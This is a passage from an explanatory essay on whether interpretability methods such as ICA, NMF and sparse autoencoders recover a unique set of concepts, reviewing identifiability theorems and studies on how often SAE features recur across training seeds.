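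Concepts can be transformed in many ways, such as by mixing two of them. Some transformations turn one permitted distribution of concepts into another. Some can be undone by switching to another permitted mixing rule, so that the activations stay the same. A transformation with both properties cannot be detected from the activations. The theorem is that, under some technical conditions, the concepts are identifiable if all transformations with both properties are harmless.

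NMF follows the same pattern. The matrix R must keep the codes UR non-negative, and R⁻¹ must keep the concept vectors non-negative. Many mixing matrices do both for the original four inputs, but none do once the two extra inputs are added.

Squires and Ravikumar give the example of independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for concepts whose amounts are statistically independent. If each concept's amount follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1, the cloud of codes is round and looks the same after any rotation, so no amount of data can reveal the original concepts.

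Comon showed in 1994 that the problem disappears if at most one concept is Gaussian. In the square of animals, for example, the two coordinates are independent, since knowing that an animal is a cat doesn't help to predict its second coordinate. If we rotate the square by 45 degrees, the corners move to (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41), (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). One coordinate is then zero whenever the other isn't, so they are no longer independent and ICA rules out the rotation. PCA can't rule it out, because it only uses variances and correlations, which the rotation doesn't change. Squires and Ravikumar conclude that the concepts are unique except for their order, but their signs can also change, since reversing a concept preserves its independence and variance.

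The result for sparse dictionaries is the most relevant to SAEs. Suppose each input contains at most s concepts. If any 2s of the concept vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then the dictionary is unique up to order and scale. One step of the proof shows that two different codes cannot give the same activations. Subtracting one code from the other would leave a weighted sum of at most 2s concept vectors equal to zero, which linear independence rules out. The three vectors spaced evenly around a circle meet this condition for s = 1 but not for s = 2, because one unit each of concepts 1 and 2 gives the same activations as −1 unit of concept 3.

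SAEs don't enforce this condition, so Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking it after training. An exact check is NP-hard, but there are quick lower bounds based on how much the vectors overlap. If the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two vectors is μ, then any set of fewer than 1 + 1/μ vectors is linearly independent. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues report a μ of 0.73 for a standard SAE with 2,000 concepts, so the bound guarantees independence only for pairs of vectors. That is enough for inputs with a single concept, but this SAE used about 200 per input. The dictionary may still meet the condition, but this bound is too weak to confirm it.

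All these guarantees assume that the activations come from a particular kind of model. Squires and Ravikumar list the case where they don't as an open problem. The theorems also describe what an ideal method could learn from unlimited data, so they don't guarantee the result of an algorithm that stops early, as k-means did.

### Retraining a sparse autoencoder

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features of two SAEs one to one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. They did this once with the features' encoder vectors and once with their decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a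 similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two SAEs trained on activations from Pythia 160M, a small language model, had about 33,000 features each and shared 42% of them. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30%. SAEs shared a smaller fraction when they had more features or allowed more active features per token. Longer training increased the overlap.

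Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model's description of it scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active, above the average of 0.72. The most similar feature in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of words. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but a single run would still miss many interpretable features.

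The threshold of 0.7 is also lenient. In the small example, (3, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.95, so the two NMF solutions would count as the same concepts under this test, even though they divide responsibility for P2's logit differently.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the SAE's training objective, which has many local optima. If that is the whole explanation, the seeds are like bad starts in k-means, and a best dictionary might still exist. If many dictionaries are about equally good, as with NMF solutions, better optimisation wouldn't make the runs agree. The share of features that the runs have in common doesn't distinguish these cases.

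The amount of overlap also depends on the kind of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an older design that penalises the total size of the codes than with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest codes. Song and colleagues found more overlap with TopK. A larger study in 2026, discussed below, supports Paulo and Belrose's result.

### Did the archetypal constraint make SAEs stable?

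Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs largely to fix this instability. These SAEs build their concept vectors by averaging k-means centres, and a relaxed version allows small departures from the averages. On the image network DINOv2, matched vectors from different runs of the relaxed version had an average similarity of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for a TopK SAE.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that this comparison doesn't test the constraint. Every archetypal run used the same k-means centres and started each concept vector at one of them, so the dictionaries were identical before training, while the standard SAEs started from different random vectors. They distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where runs that start with different dictionaries become more alike, and only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine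 the concepts.

They tested this by training archetypal SAEs from different random starts on one layer of Pythia 160M. The distance between two dictionaries, measured as one minus the cosine similarity of the closest vectors, fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. It fell to 0.17 for an ordinary TopK SAE, so the archetypal constraint seemed to slow convergence.

They also gave an ordinary SAE the same starting point as the archetypal version. In the table, a lower distance means two dictionaries are more similar, and R² is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

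| SAE | DINOv2, distance | DINOv2, R² | Pythia, distance | Pythia, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, k-means start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, k-means start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

An ordinary SAE that starts from the k-means centres is more stable than the archetypal SAE and reconstructs the activations better. This is strong evidence that the stability in these two settings came from the shared starting point rather than the archetypal constraint.

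Brzozowski and Chung also object to using cosine similarity on activations that aren't centred. If all the activations lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, any two k-means centres look similar. The average similarity between different centres was 0.30 for DINOv2 and 0.36 for Pythia before centring, and about zero for both afterwards. *Archetypal SAE* describes standardising the activations, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

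Their experiments cover only photographs of rabbits and one layer of one language model, and they didn't search for better settings, so the constraint might help elsewhere. It may also have other benefits, since they didn't repeat the collage test, in which archetypal SAEs did best. Fel and colleagues also report that archetypal concept vectors align better with the weight vectors of an image classifier's classes. On ResNet50, the average similarity between each class's weight vector and its best-matching concept vector was about 0.6, compared with 0.23–0.33 for a TopK SAE. But the classifier uses a class's weight vector to compute a score from the activations, while an SAE combines concept vectors to reconstruct the activations, so even a correct dictionary needn't match the weight vectors closely.

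A fixed starting point helps an analyst reproduce a result, but it doesn't make the result more likely to be true.

### Unstable features in a shared subspace

A feature that fails to reappear may be missing from the new dictionary, or the new dictionary may describe the same part of activation space with different vectors. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried to distinguish these cases by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature, they counted how many other runs contained a writing vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of runs contained a match, and unstable if at most 5% did.

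Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. This looks better than Paulo and Belrose's 42% and 30%, but the studies used different models, and only Paulo and Belrose required the reading vectors to match. The proportions varied with the kind of SAE.

| SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total size | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
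| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most stable kind of SAE reconstructs the activations least accurately. In the TopK SAEs, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens of training.

Unstable features had less effect on the model's predictions. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for this by removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

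The unstable features were much more consistent across runs as a group than individually. Their vectors were spread over fewer dimensions than those of stable features, and their main directions in one run accounted well for the unstable features in other runs. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their vectors in one run worked almost as well on another run.

Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial dataset to show how this can happen. They created 100 true concept vectors in 32 dimensions, 80 in general positions and 20 in a single plane, and made each activation vector the sum of eight of them. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. Twenty vectors in a plane overlap so much that many different sets can reconstruct the same activations. This is the same freedom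 as with the matrix R, but it applies to only part of the dictionary.

Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. By their measure, the unstable vectors also spread over about 60% of the layer's dimensions. Any two subspaces of that size must share at least a fifth of the layer's dimensions, so some overlap between runs would occur by chance.

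### Is any concept set the network's own?

Researchers draw different conclusions from this evidence. Some believe that a network has a true set of features, and that methods with better assumptions will find it. Squires and Ravikumar's programme fits this view, since they want new methods to guarantee a unique solution. The artificial data support it, because SAEs recovered the 80 identifiable concepts. A control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues also supports it. They trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found few stable features, so the stable features of the trained model probably reflect something it learned. Automatic descriptions of the random model's features could still score highly, so readable features alone would have been much weaker evidence.

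But the concepts a method returns can be unique without being the ones the network uses. PCA almost always returns a unique set of directions because the analyst requires them to be orthogonal and ordered by variance, and the network's concepts may meet neither requirement. The guarantees in these theorems also depend on assumptions, and nobody has shown that real activations satisfy them.

Paulo and Belrose take the opposite position, that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of what the model truly uses. The strongest evidence for this is that larger dictionaries overlap less, although we might expect a more thorough search for real features to converge. They also cite work in which a second SAE broke an SAE's features down into more specific ones, so there may be no natural level at which to stop. The difference between stable and unstable features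 is harder to explain on this view. If every decomposition were only a convenient description, there would be no obvious reason for half the features to recur in nearly every run and account for most of the model's performance.

The disagreement partly depends on what a concept is. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, contrast the view that concepts exist independently of their examples with the view that a concept is the set of things it applies to. They adopt the second because people interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. One human concept can then correspond to several SAE features, and one feature to several human concepts, without either being wrong. NMF is still ambiguous under this definition. The vector (3, 1) applies to P1 and P2, while (1, 0) applies to all four inputs, so the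 two solutions contain different concepts.

A third option is to make claims about subspaces instead of individual vectors, as the results of Gerasimov and colleagues suggest. One reason is that if R mixes concepts only within a group, the group's total contribution to the activations stays the same, and so does its total contribution to a linear head's logit. In the small example, P2's shares change from 10 and 0 to 12 and −2, but still add up to 10. However, a subspace may be too large to mean anything to a person. Here the group contains both concepts and fills the whole activation space, so we learn only that P2's logit is 10.

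Individual concepts may still be recoverable with information from outside the activation matrix. Suppose the next layer has a neuron that computes max(0, 3 × eyes − mouth). It outputs 8 for P1, 16 for P2 and 0 for both P3 and P4, so its output depends on the amount of (3, 1) but not on the amount of (1, 3). That would be a reason to prefer these vectors to (1, 0) and (0, 1), although both pairs reconstruct the activations perfectly. K-means, PCA and NMF can't use this evidence because their only input is the activation matrix.
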